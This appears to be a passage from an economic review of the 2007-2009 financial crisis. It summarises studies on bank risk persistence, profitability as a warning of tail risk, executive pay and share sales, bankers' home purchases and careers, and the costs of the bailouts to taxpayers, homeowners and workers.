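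"This Time Is the Same" covers 347 US financial firms, mostly banks, that existed in both 1998 and 2006. The average firm's shares fell 26% between the start of August 1998 and their lowest point that year. For each extra percentage point that a firm's shares fell in 1998, its shareholders tended to lose another 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008, when the average loss was 31% a year. After adjustment for size, leverage and other differences, a firm's 1998 record still predicted its losses in the later crisis almost as well as its 2006 leverage did.

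Firms that did worse in 1998 were also more likely to fail. Of the 347 firms, 26 (7.5%) had failed by the end of 2009. A firm whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (about 12.5 percentage points) lower than another's was 5 percentage points more likely to fail.

The link came almost entirely from the worst performers. Firms in the bottom fifth in 1998 did 23 points a year worse in the later crisis than firms in the top fifth, while the three groups in between did not differ clearly from the top. The link also appeared only among the larger half of the firms. A bad result in 1998 made a bad result in 2008 more likely, but far from certain. Fifty-one firms were in the worst third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected if the two crises had been unrelated.

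These 51 firms differed from the rest in ways that were visible beforehand:

| Before the crisis of | Firms in the worst third both times | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1998: share of liabilities that were short-term debt | 27% | 9% |
| 1998: share from customer deposits | 59% | 84% |
| 2007: share of liabilities that were short-term debt | 18% | 8.5% |
| 2007: share from customer deposits | 65% | 79% |

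Their leverage was about 30% higher than that of other firms before each crisis. Their assets had grown 45% faster in the three years before 1998 and 70% faster in the three years before 2007.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that the link between a bank's performance in the 1998 crisis and in the later one was neither stronger nor weaker at the 43% of firms that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. This suggests that reckless chief executives were not responsible for the link, and that living through a crisis at the same bank did not make executives noticeably more careful. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers in both crises, said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98." The firm went bankrupt six months later. Some banks may have learned, though. One Goldman Sachs executive, remembering 1998, got permission in 2004 to replace some of the firm's short-term borrowing with longer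 loans.

The economists conclude that something in a bank's business model persists from one crisis to the next, though they admit they can't say exactly what. Adding asset growth to the calculation weakens the link between the crises by a quarter, while adding short-term funding leaves it unchanged. They also can't rule out that some banks moved after 1998 into assets that looked safer, such as highly rated mortgage bonds, and then lost money on them.

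Their later study of loan growth, by contrast, found that banks often switched between fast and slow growth. Of the 596 banks in its main comparison, 256 were in the fastest-growing quarter at one time and the slowest-growing quarter at another. In a summary of the study, they argue that this is evidence against lasting differences in business models or incentives. The two findings could both hold if banks grow in bursts but change how they fund themselves more slowly. Even so, the findings make it hard to sort banks into permanently aggressive and permanently cautious types.

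Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no relation between a firm's losses in 1998 and its share returns between July 2005 and December 2006, at the height of the boom. Shareholders in the firms that were more exposed to a crisis therefore earned no detectable extra return in those eighteen months. But this period does not cover the whole boom, and they accept that the risk could still have been worthwhile for shareholders on average.

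Looking directly at 2006 returns, they found that the firms whose shares had done best that year did worse in the crisis. *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) found the same among large banks in many countries. In that sample, banks with more leverage also did worse, as did banks whose boards were friendlier to shareholders. The result for boards is easier to explain if shareholders wanted the risk, as in the risk-shifting model, or did not see it, than if the main problem was managers disobeying them.

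### High profits as a warning sign

A bank's profits in good years may indicate how much it will lose in bad ones. *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report* (Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam, 2023) starts from the premise that if two banks buy assets at fair prices in a competitive market, the one that earns more in normal times must lose more in a crisis.

Let π be the chance of a crisis that is built into market prices. Let *R*ᵤ be a bank's return on equity in normal times, *R*_d its return in a crisis, and *R*_F the return on a safe asset. Then

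*R*_d − *R*_F = −((1 − π)/π) × (*R*ᵤ − *R*_F).

If π is 5%, each percentage point that a bank earns above the safe return in normal times implies a return 19 points below the safe return in a crisis. If π is 2%, the shortfall is 49 points, because a rarer crisis has to bring a larger loss to offset the same yearly gain. This applies the arithmetic of the fund manager Oz to a whole bank.

To test the idea, the economists recorded each bank's return on equity in the year before a crisis began. They then measured how far its shares fell, on average, on days when bank shares as a whole did very badly. They did this for the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, the mortgage crisis of 2007–2010 and the run of regional bank failures in 2023 that began with Silicon Valley Bank.

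The more profitable banks' shares fell further in all three crises. A return on equity one standard deviation higher went with a fall that was larger by 0.36 standard deviations in the first crisis, 0.53 in the mortgage crisis and 0.18 in 2023. The mortgage crisis had 170 bad days, and on a typical one the average bank's shares fell 1.9%. On such a day, shares in a bank that earned 30% on its equity in 2006 would have fallen almost one percentage point more than shares in a bank that earned 20%.

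The 2023 test is especially useful because Meiselman and colleagues finished their first draft before that crisis. The effect was weaker, but they had only seven bad days to measure it on. The danger was also different, since banks lost money in 2023 because interest rates rose, not because borrowers defaulted. Warning signs from one crisis tended to fail in the next. For example, banks with more income from fees and trading did worse in the mortgage crisis but better in 2023.

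Return on equity also predicted the falls better than risk-weighted assets, the measure regulators use to decide how much capital a bank needs. That measure depends on how the bank classifies its own assets, so a bank can look safer by classifying them generously. A high profit is harder to disguise because the bank wants its shareholders to see it.

Some banks earn high profits because they have few competitors, so the main tests leave out banks that specialize in credit cards or in managing trusts. Chicago Booth's *Four Ways to Avoid the Next Silicon Valley Bank* points out that profits don't always arrive at the same time as the risk, so the warning may come late. A share price that falls sharply on bad days may also recover on good ones, so these results measure exposure to a crisis, not the final loss.

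Still, the study casts doubt on the common practice of using profit to judge which competitor is better run. In many cases, the more profitable banks of 2006 earned their extra profit by taking on tail risk, though a less profitable rival's board would probably have concluded that they were better run.

Share prices also gave investors some warning, though the evidence is mixed. Meiselman and colleagues found that banks whose shares moved more with the stock market before a crisis were hit harder during it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found the reverse for 2007–2008, using share-price movements from 2004 to 2006.

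### The 2004 rule and the leverage of investment banks

Many accounts of the crash blame the SEC's 2004 decision to let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital their brokerage businesses needed. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued in 2008 that the old rule had limited a brokerage's debt to about 12 times its capital and that the change had let the firms borrow much more. Newspapers and economists then repeated the story that leverage had jumped from about 12:1 to more than 30:1.

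The story compares two different measures of leverage. The old limit applied to the brokerage subsidiary and left out some of its debts, and the big firms had long used an alternative test without that limit. The 30 to 1 figure is the leverage of the whole parent company, which was already high long before 2004. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that it had 1998 data for four of the five firms. Three of them had leverage of 28 to 1 or more at the end of that year, which was higher than their leverage at the end of 2006.

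So the 2004 rule did not cause leverage to jump from 12 to 30, though it may still have done some harm. The investment banks' leverage fell after 1998 and rose again in the years before the crash, and a stricter rule might have slowed that rise. But the firms had reached similar levels under the old rule, so the rise did not require the new one. Fahlenbrach and colleagues make a related point about the whole sample. A bank's losses in 1998 help to predict its losses ten years later, so part of what went wrong must have been present before the SEC acted.

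Meiselman and colleagues estimate that the typical listed bank's leverage fell over two decades, from 16.9 to 1 in 1986 to 13.4 to 1 in 2006, excluding assets such as goodwill that a bank could not sell in an emergency. But published ratios can leave out borrowing if a bank moves assets and debt into a separate company whose losses it has promised to cover, as Citibank did with its conduits. For example, a bank with $100 million of assets and $8 million of equity has leverage of 12.5 to 1. If it moves $20 million of assets and the same amount of debt into such a company, its reported leverage drops to 10 to 1, but its risk and return on equity stay the same.

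Leverage made the crisis worse for more leveraged firms. In the sample Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied, a firm with leverage one standard deviation above another's lost about 7 percentage points more a year in 2007 and 2008. However, leverage did not help predict which firms would fail, perhaps because a funding freeze can bring down a firm with moderate leverage.

### Banks that drop out of the data

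All these studies leave out some of the banks that matter most. A bank that fails or is sold no longer has a share price, so a study that needs three years of prices will exclude it. If reckless banks disappear more often than careful ones, the studies will understate how badly reckless banks did.

The disappearance of banks from the stock market mattered less in the study of loan growth than one might fear. Only 22 of the banks left through bankruptcy or liquidation, while 387 left through mergers, according to the March 2016 draft. Some of those mergers were rescues, including the sales of Countrywide and Wachovia, but most were not. Fast growers were less likely to disappear than slow growers. When the economists counted each bank's returns up to its last day of trading, the fast growers still did clearly worse.

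The comparison of 1998 and 2008 has a larger gap because it includes only firms that existed at both dates. It leaves out banks that failed or were sold in between, as well as every lender that joined the stock market after July 1998. Some of the most aggressive mortgage lenders may be among them. The economists did account for firms that disappeared during the crisis itself by counting a sale below the market price as a failure. Bear Stearns, sold at a 67% discount, and Countrywide, sold at an 8% discount, therefore count as failures.

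Results from Meiselman and colleagues suggest how much looking only at surviving banks can understate the link between profitability and losses in a crisis. Across all three crises they studied, a return on equity one standard deviation higher was associated with falls on bad days that were 0.30 standard deviations larger. When they compared each bank only with itself, which required banks present in at least two crises, the figure was 0.21. The change of method may explain part of the drop, but the banks that did worst in an earlier crisis were often missing from the next one.

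Missing banks can also hide gains. Owners who sold an aggressive lender for a high price in 2006 did very well, and the losses then appeared in the buyer's accounts. A study that follows the surviving company will include those losses but omit the sellers' gains.

In *Failing Banks* (2024), Correia, Luck and Verner assembled the accounts of most US commercial banks since the 1860s, including thousands that failed. Many of the failed banks had grown quickly some years earlier, had come to rely on expensive funding in place of ordinary deposits, and had then shrunk as their losses mounted. Studying only failures leaves out the fast growers that survived, so they also tested whether a bank's published accounts could predict failure. They found that simple figures, such as losses and dependence on expensive funding, predicted it well, even before 1934, when the United States had no federal deposit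 insurance. Government protection may encourage banks to take risks, but banks failed in much the same way without it.

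## Bankers' pay, personal investments and later careers

Bankers' personal finances are better evidence of what they believed than their banks' accounts, which show how much risk the banks took. A banker who expected a crash had good reason to sell bank shares, and perhaps a house, before it came.

### What the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman kept

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) used SEC filings to check whether the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost their fortunes when the firms collapsed. Many commentators had assumed they did, and concluded that they could not have seen the danger. The study followed the top five executives of each firm from 2000 to 2008. For each executive, it added up cash bonuses, proceeds from selling shares, and whatever was left after the collapse, then compared the total with the value of the shares and options they held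 at the start.

The table gives their results in millions of dollars, adjusted for inflation and leaving out salaries.

| | James Cayne, Bear Stearns | Four other Bear Stearns executives | Richard Fuld, Lehman | Four other Lehman executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 360 | 438 | 301 | 300 |
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 239 | 62 | 102 |
| Share sales | 289 | 817 | 461 | 389 |
| Left after the collapse | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
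| Net gain | 28 | 636 | 222 | 191 |

The ten executives came out more than $1 billion ahead, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. The true gain may be larger, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed pay as zero and valued some of the starting holdings at later, higher prices.

Four of the team's five members made nearly all of its gain. The fifth, Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, finished only 8% ahead after nine years. At the end he still owned more than twice as many shares as he had sold.

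Neither firm took back any bonuses. Before Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, its pay committee had awarded bonuses for 2007, citing record earnings and praising the firm's risk controls.

Both firms already made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, the kind of delay reformers often recommend. The wait did little to restrain long-serving executives, because another old award became free to sell every year. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise as soon as the share price passed certain levels, usually within a year.

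These figures fit the two-bank example, in which a manager profits from a strategy that is bad for the owners. But they don't show that the executives earned more than they would have at a careful firm, or that their pay changed any decision. As Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge, executives who saw no danger would have taken the same risks under any pay contract.

### Chief executives who held on to their shares

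Cayne sold his last 5.6 million shares for $61 million in March 2008. They had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Fuld's shares fell from $931 million to nothing. Neither man would have kept so much stock if he had expected his firm to collapse.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that most other bank chief executives had also kept their shares. Their sample covers 95 large US banks, including the investment banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive owned shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay. Over the next two years, the average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, about half their value. The median loss was $5.1 million, or roughly two years' pay. More than three quarters reported no sales of shares they already owned, and the filings contain no sign that any of them had hedged against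 a fall.

Economists have traditionally expected managers with a lot of their own money in a firm to look after it better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake by how many dollars he or she gained when the bank's shares rose 1%. Among banks of similar size and past performance, a stake one standard deviation larger went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. This result depends partly on the measure, since a chief executive's percentage ownership had no clear link to share returns. Neither large cash bonuses nor stock options predicted worse results.

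The two economists think these chief executives took risks they mistakenly believed would benefit shareholders. This is plausible, but a large stake in the bank could also encourage an executive to shift risk onto others, because it gives the executive the same interests as a shareholder. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that managers were betraying their shareholders, but not against the idea that both groups were gambling with other people's money.

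The two pay studies reach different but compatible results because they start counting at different dates. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, when bank shares were near their peak, and Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000. Fuld lost about $900 million counting from 2006 but gained $222 million counting from 2000. He kept one fortune and lost a larger one that existed only while Lehman's share price stayed high. The later starting date is more useful for judging what he expected in 2007, and the earlier one for judging whether the boom paid. Fahlenbrach and Stulz did not add up what the other chief executives had taken out before 2007, so we can't say whether the typical one made money overall.

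Measuring from the end of 2006 also misses executives who sold earlier. Akin, Marin and Peydro (2020), in *Anticipating the financial crisis*, looked at share sales before mid-2006, when house prices peaked. Banks whose top five executives had sold more shares did worse in the crisis. Among banks with heavy exposure to the housing boom, a one-standard-deviation increase in sales was associated with a share return 13.33 percentage points lower. Akin and colleagues conclude that insiders knew their banks were taking excessive risks. Yet the executives who sold did not reduce their banks' exposure to real estate.

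The executives' share sales are the best evidence that people at the top knew about the risk, but the sales have other possible explanations. An executive with most of his wealth in one risky bank has good reason to sell some shares even if he expects no crash. The timing of sales also differed between Bear Stearns and Lehman. Bear Stearns's top five executives sold $318 million of shares in 2003 but only $46 million in 2006, so they were selling less as the danger grew. Lehman's top five sold the most in 2005 and 2006, about $170 million each year.

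### The homes of 400 securitization managers

Chief executives may not have known what was in their banks' mortgage bonds, but the people who priced and traded the bonds should have. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether these people saw the crash coming by looking at what they did with their own homes. A home is a large investment for almost anyone, and bankers' bonuses don't depend on when they sell theirs.

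The economists picked 400 people from the attendance list of the securitization industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were mid-level managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, at banks, mortgage lenders and investment funds. The economists used public property records to trace the homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010, and did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom, which might have led people to buy houses whatever they thought of the market.

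A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold a home before it. Timing a sale is hard and moving is expensive, so the economists also checked whether managers had at least avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one between 2004 and 2006. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005, when the managers bought most heavily.

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
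|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The managers bought more homes and sold fewer. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, they made nearly 7 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, a gap unlikely to be chance. The other differences are less certain. The extra buying was stronger in Southern California than around New York, although California had the bigger boom and crash.

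The managers lost money by trading homes. Over the whole period, their homes and cash together returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' did, and more than half of that gap came from when and where they bought and sold. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that bought them. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest, such as Lehman and Countrywide, did worse than those at the firms that held up best. If the issuers had sold bonds that they expected a housing crash to ruin, we would expect their managers to have done better with their own homes than the buyers' managers did.

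The managers' average income, as stated on mortgage applications, rose from about $246,000 before 2004 to $339,000 during the boom, but the prices they paid for homes rose even faster, from 3.2 times their income on average to 3.4 times. If they had expected a crash to end their bonuses and bought only because they had money to spend, they should have chosen cheaper homes relative to their income. They also didn't leave more of the risk with their lenders, since they borrowed about 80% of the price, much like everyone else.

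Some of the managers sold in 2007 and 2008. Those sales came mainly from people who had changed or lost their jobs, so the sales don't look like attempts to get out at the top of the market.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show. The study also tests only whether the managers expected a broad fall in house prices. A trader could have thought subprime bonds were bad investments while expecting a house in a rich suburb to keep its value. Some people outside the industry may have anticipated the fall better. In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did.

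Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the theory that Wall Street professionals were riding a bubble they expected to burst. It fits the theory of neglected risk much better.

### Careers after the crash

Bankers who expected to lose their careers if their deals failed would have had a reason to be careful, regardless of their bonuses. In *Do labor markets discipline?*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) examined whether those who had worked on mortgage securities did lose their careers, by comparing senior bankers in that business with similar colleagues elsewhere in the same banks.

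The mortgage bankers kept their jobs, won promotions and found work at other firms about as often as their colleagues. This was true even of those who had signed deals that had heavy losses, contained a lot of misreported loan information or led to lawsuits. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Fraud Revealed as Key to Financial Crash*, 47% of the people in mortgage-securities departments won promotions after the crash. Bankers in other departments did about as well.

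Few faced criminal punishment either. UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) reports that only one US investment banker went to prison over mortgage securities, whereas courts convicted more than 1,700 bankers after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The first figure covers only investment bankers who were imprisoned, while the second covers convicted bankers of any kind, but the gap is still very large.

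Griffin and colleagues considered whether banks had delayed punishment, punished only a few people, or protected staff while lawsuits were under way. They think none of these explains the result, and that it fits the simpler explanation that senior managers had approved of the business. If so, a bank would have found it hard to dismiss staff for doing what it had asked.

A more innocent explanation is that employers may not have blamed individuals for losses that hit every bank at once, just as investors don't in Rajan's model of bank managers. This could explain why bankers kept their jobs after deals that simply lost money. It is less convincing for deals with a lot of false information about the loans, which falling house prices did not cause. Griffin has disclosed that he owns a firm that consults on mortgage fraud, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason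 to find that bankers kept their jobs.

Joining the boom turned out to carry little career risk for bankers. The Irish bankers who spoke to Peter Nyberg thought they could have lost their jobs for arguing for caution. A banker who cared mainly about his career would therefore have gone along with his colleagues, even if he had doubts.

### Knowing risk, mistaken belief and the remedies

The evidence best supports the view that many people in the business knew they were making or selling bad loans, but few expected house prices to crash nationwide. A banker could believe that a borrower had lied about his income and still think the loan was safe enough as long as house prices kept rising.

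So standards fell partly because some people knowingly defected. Bitner saw the deceptive loan files, and Mozilo called one of Countrywide's own products toxic. According to the American Economic Association's *Fraud and the financial crisis* (2022), Griffin's review of the research found that conflicts of interest among banks, rating agencies and others were a key cause of the crisis. But people across the industry seem to have underestimated how bad the crash would be. The mortgage managers bought more houses, most chief executives kept their shares, and Citigroup kept the super-senior tranches that Prince said he had thought safe. The main evidence against this is that some executives sold shares early, which suggests they knew their banks were risky but not that they expected them to fail.

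If bankers knowingly took risks for which others would pay, they should bear more of the cost themselves, but that remedy may do nothing if the risk-taking had another cause. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that many governments' pay reforms after the crash assumed that pay had caused excessive risk-taking.

Even if Bear Stearns and Lehman had recovered every bonus paid since 2000, their executive teams would still have been about $337 million and $249 million ahead, respectively, because most of their money came from selling shares. After later bank failures, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that money is difficult to recover once people have spent it, and proposed holding part of executives' pay in a common fund that they would lose if the bank failed. Akin and colleagues suggest in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Was the Financial Crisis Anticipated?* that banning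 insiders from trading their bank's shares might reduce risk-taking, though they want more research before recommending a total ban. Griffin favours tougher penalties for individuals, including prison.

These measures would do little to restrain a banker who sincerely sees no danger, because he doesn't expect to lose his deferred pay. In 2006 many chief executives already had several years' pay tied up in their banks' shares, and these holdings did not make their banks safer. Cheng and colleagues warn that changing pay contracts alone may not prevent the next crisis, and suggest that markets need securities that reward people for finding out about rare disasters.

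A limit on leverage works whether bankers are reckless or mistaken, because the extra equity absorbs losses in either case. Bebchuk and colleagues would also reform pay, even if mistaken optimism caused the last crisis, because the same incentives could tempt bankers who foresee the next one to take the risks anyway.

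## Who paid for the crash

The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers made money over the boom and crash as a whole, so other people bore most of the cost. Lucas's *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019) estimated what the government's rescues cost taxpayers. The Government Accountability Office's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) reviewed the harm to households and the economy. *How Bad Was It?* (Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, 2013), written for the Dallas Fed, estimated how much output the country lost.

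| Group | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Nearly all of Fannie Mae's market value, about $65 billion in 2007; no total for all firms | Fannie Mae's strategic plan |
| Investors in subprime CDOs | $420 billion | Cordell and colleagues |
| Creditors of rescued firms | Little, and they gained from the rescues | Lucas |
| Taxpayers | $498 billion at the time of the rescues, much less in final cash | Lucas |
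| Surviving banks | Charges to refill the deposit-insurance fund, outside the $498 billion | Lucas |
| Homeowners | $9.1 trillion of home equity, 2005–2011 | GAO |
| Workers | 8.7 million jobs | Atkinson and colleagues |

The rows overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. A rescue moves money from taxpayers to creditors without destroying it, and a fall in house prices hurts owners but helps future buyers.

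### Shareholders and creditors

Common shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost almost everything. Citigroup's shareholders kept their shares, but the price fell to $0.97 in March 2009 and the Treasury ended up owning about a third of the company. At the average firm that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied, shareholders lost 31% a year during the crisis.

Shareholders collect the gains in good years, so most of these losses fell on people who had accepted the risk. But people who bought bank shares in 2007 had missed the earlier gains, and many shares belonged to pension funds, whose members had no say in how the banks were run. Officials at one large pension fund told GAO they had to sell shares at depressed prices during the crisis to raise cash.

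The banks that built CDOs bore part of the $420 billion lost on them. Creditors' losses depended largely on whether the government stepped in. Lehman's creditors had to make their claims in bankruptcy court, while creditors of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Citigroup, which were rescued, did much better. Lucas finds that unsecured creditors (lenders without collateral) gained the most when a rescue came, because by then the shares were close to worthless. Shareholders had gained earlier, while the expectation of a rescue kept borrowing cheap.

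Lucas cites an estimate by Veronesi and Zingales that the rescue of the large banks raised the value of claims on them by $131 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 billion to $47 billion. The gain could exceed the cost because the rescue made expensive bankruptcies less likely. Lucas knew of no study identifying the banks' creditors, so it's unclear how much of the gain went to ordinary savers. Foreign governments held large amounts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt. In June 2009, China alone held $454 billion of long-term US agency debt, which includes the debt of those two companies.

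### Two ways to cost a rescue

Politicians and newspapers usually measure the cost of a rescue by comparing the cash the government paid out with the cash it got back. The Treasury paid Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac $187 billion and had collected $245 billion from them by 2014, a profit of $58 billion. Most banks repaid the money they received from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion rescue programme of October 2008. TARP as a whole lost about $30 billion in cash, because of its spending on the insurer AIG, the carmakers and grants to prevent foreclosures.

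Lucas prefers the fair-value method, which defines the cost of a rescue as the amount the government paid above what a private investor would have paid at the time for whatever the government received in return. By this method the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cost $311 billion and TARP cost $90 billion. Another $60 billion went through the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages, and smaller programmes bring the total to $498 billion. The journal version, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), puts this at 3.5% of US output in 2009.

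The cash count leaves out the risk that the government would lose its money and the time it waited to be repaid. If you insure a neighbour's house for free, you give them something valuable even if the house never burns down. Judging a rescue only by the cash that came back means overlooking the tail risk, the same mistake the investors in Oz's hedge fund made. Fair value also gives extra weight to losses that would come in a deep recession, when taxpayers can least afford them.

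The date of an estimate affects the result as much as the method does. In 2006, Lucas and a co-author estimated that rescues of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would cost about $8 billion over the following ten years. A rescue seemed unlikely then, and the one that came was far worse than most outcomes in their model. Measured as of the crisis, the rescue cost $311 billion, yet by 2014 it had earned $58 billion in cash.

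The $498 billion is a rough figure. For TARP, Lucas assumes the Treasury would pay out another $100 billion on similar terms. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the estimate relies on interest rates for very large mortgages, and those rates may have been unusually high because of the crisis. The total is $438 billion without the housing agency's $60 billion, which went to home buyers.

The claims that the bailouts made a profit and that they were a huge gift can both be true. Cash is the better measure of what taxpayers had lost in the end, and fair value of what the rescued firms and their creditors received.

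### Citigroup's rescue

The Treasury invested $25 billion in Citigroup in October 2008, under a programme meant for healthy banks. Within weeks, depositors and lenders were withdrawing their money. Over the weekend of 21–23 November, officials arranged a second investment of $20 billion and a guarantee on about $300 billion of the bank's assets.

The Treasury's cash bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything, and warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a set price. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Valuing Treasury’s Acquisitions* (2009) reports a valuation firm's estimate of what these securities were worth just after each announcement. The cash results come from *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by TARP's inspector general, SIGTARP. The table gives both in billions of dollars.

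| | Treasury paid | Value at the time | Cash received by December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | 25.0 | 15.5 | 31.9 |
| Second investment | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Dividends | – | Included above | 2.9 |
| Payment for the guarantee | – | Not valued | 2.2 |
| Total | 45.0 | 25.5 | 57.0 |

By fair value, the Treasury overpaid by $19.5 billion. By the cash count, it made $12 billion.

The subsidy came from the low dividend rate. The second investment paid the Treasury 8% a year, about half the return that the market would have demanded. A private investor who bought the same securities for $10 billion, their estimated value, would have earned 16% a year in dividends.

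The later profit doesn't prove the valuation wrong, because the Treasury took a risk that turned out well. Leaving out the guarantee, it received about $55 billion. If the only possible outcomes had been getting back $55 billion or nothing, a price of $25.5 billion would imply a 46% chance of getting the money back, before any allowance for delay or risk aversion.

The Treasury could easily have lost money. In 2009 it exchanged its first investment for 7.7 billion ordinary shares, which would have been worth about $7.5 billion at that March's low of $0.97 a share. It sold them in 2010 for an average of $4.14 each.

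The guarantee had tougher terms. Citigroup had asked the government to cover every loss on the assets, but it had to bear the first $39.5 billion of losses and 10% of anything beyond that. The Treasury would then pay up to $5 billion and the FDIC up to $10 billion, and the New York Fed would lend against the remaining assets. Citigroup paid for the guarantee with about $7 billion of preferred shares.

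In March 2009 the investment firm BlackRock projected losses of $32.7 billion on these assets, or $50.8 billion in a severe case. The severe case would have cost the Treasury and the FDIC a combined $10 billion or so, $3 billion more than the face value of the shares they received. When the guarantee ended in December 2009, losses had reached only $10.2 billion, and Citigroup had borne all of them.

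A New York Fed official told SIGTARP that the deal worked by convincing nervous investors that the government was taking the risk, although most of it stayed with Citigroup. On the first trading day after the announcement, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Citigroup's debt fell from $460,000 to $360,000. The bank's creditors were largely unharmed. Neither way of calculating the rescue's cost includes the risks that bankers might take later because they expect another rescue. SIGTARP said that this effect would remain unknown until the next crisis.

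The Treasury offered the same terms to every bank in the programme for healthy banks, so the weaker ones received larger subsidies. The Congressional Oversight Panel put the subsidy at $38 for every $100 invested in Citigroup that October, compared with $7 at Wells Fargo and $5 at U.S. Bancorp. It estimated that, across all TARP investments in financial firms in 2008, the Treasury paid $254 billion for securities worth $176 billion.

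### Charges on the surviving banks

The FDIC protects depositors when a bank fails. If the losses use up its insurance fund, the law requires it to charge the surviving banks until it recovers the money. Lucas therefore counts only $10 billion as a cost to taxpayers, mainly for the chance that those banks could not pay. That figure leaves out what the banks did pay, so the $498 billion understates what the failures cost everyone except the failed firms.

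A careful bank could be charged for a reckless rival's losses even if the rival survived. An FDIC official told SIGTARP that if the Citigroup guarantee cost more than Citigroup had paid for it, the FDIC would have to collect the difference from the industry. In BlackRock's severe case, the FDIC would have paid about $5 billion and held about $3 billion of Citigroup's preferred shares, so other banks would have owed about $2 billion. The FDIC wanted to avoid charging them because they were already under severe strain.

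### Homeowners and workers

Between 2005 and 2011, US households lost about $9.1 trillion of home equity, the part of a home's value that the owner doesn't owe to a lender. House prices more than doubled in the ten years to April 2006, then fell nearly 29% by June 2009. GAO warns that the earlier prices may have been a bubble, in which case some of the lost equity came from inflated prices.

The date of purchase made a large difference. A house bought in 1996 was still worth over 40% more in 2009, before adjusting for inflation. If a family put $20,000 down on a $200,000 house in April 2006 and its price followed the national index, the house would have lost $58,000 in value by June 2009. The family would have lost its whole deposit and owed about $38,000 more than the house was worth. Its leverage at purchase was 10 to 1, close to that of many banks.

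Foreclosed families also had to move, and their credit ratings often plunged, which made it hard to buy another home. Foreclosures also hurt people who had never missed a payment, by lowering the value of nearby homes and cutting cities' property tax revenue. The $9.1 trillion figure doesn't separate foreclosed families from those who kept their homes as prices fell.

Workers lost 8.7 million jobs during the recession, or 6.3% of all jobs outside farming. Unemployment peaked at about 10% in October 2009 and stayed above 8% for more than three years. At the end of 2009, over 40% of unemployed people had been looking for work for more than 27 weeks.

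Workers who lose their jobs can earn less for years, even after they find new ones. One study in GAO's review found that people who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession were still earning 20% less than similar workers 15 to 20 years later. We can't assume the same figure for 2008, but it suggests that a count of lost jobs greatly understates the harm. People who kept their jobs suffered too. Atkinson and colleagues report that far fewer workers left their jobs voluntarily during the 2008 recession, a sign that they doubted they could find another.

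### What the country stopped producing

Economists estimate lost output by comparing what the country produced with what it would have produced without the crisis. Nobody can observe the second figure, so Atkinson and colleagues estimated it in three ways. In the first, output per person keeps growing at 2.1% a year, its average from 1984 to 2007. In the second, output per working-age adult grows at 2% a year, which gives a lower figure because the population is ageing. The third uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the economy could produce, with the effects of the recession removed.

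They also considered whether record oil prices would have caused a small recession in 2008 anyway. If so, the financial crisis caused only the additional loss. The table shows the results in trillions of 2012 dollars.

| Output without the crisis | If oil would not have caused a recession | If it would have |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth per person | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Steady growth per working-age adult | 10.9 | 9.0 |
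| Congressional Budget Office's estimate | 7.7 | 6.0 |

The estimated loss of $6 trillion to $14 trillion equals 40% to 90% of the country's 2007 output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. The estimate depends most on the choice of growth path, which changes it by about $6 trillion. The economists treat a dollar lost next year as worth 3.5% less than a dollar lost now. If they had weighted all years equally, the range would have been 47% to 112% of 2007 output.

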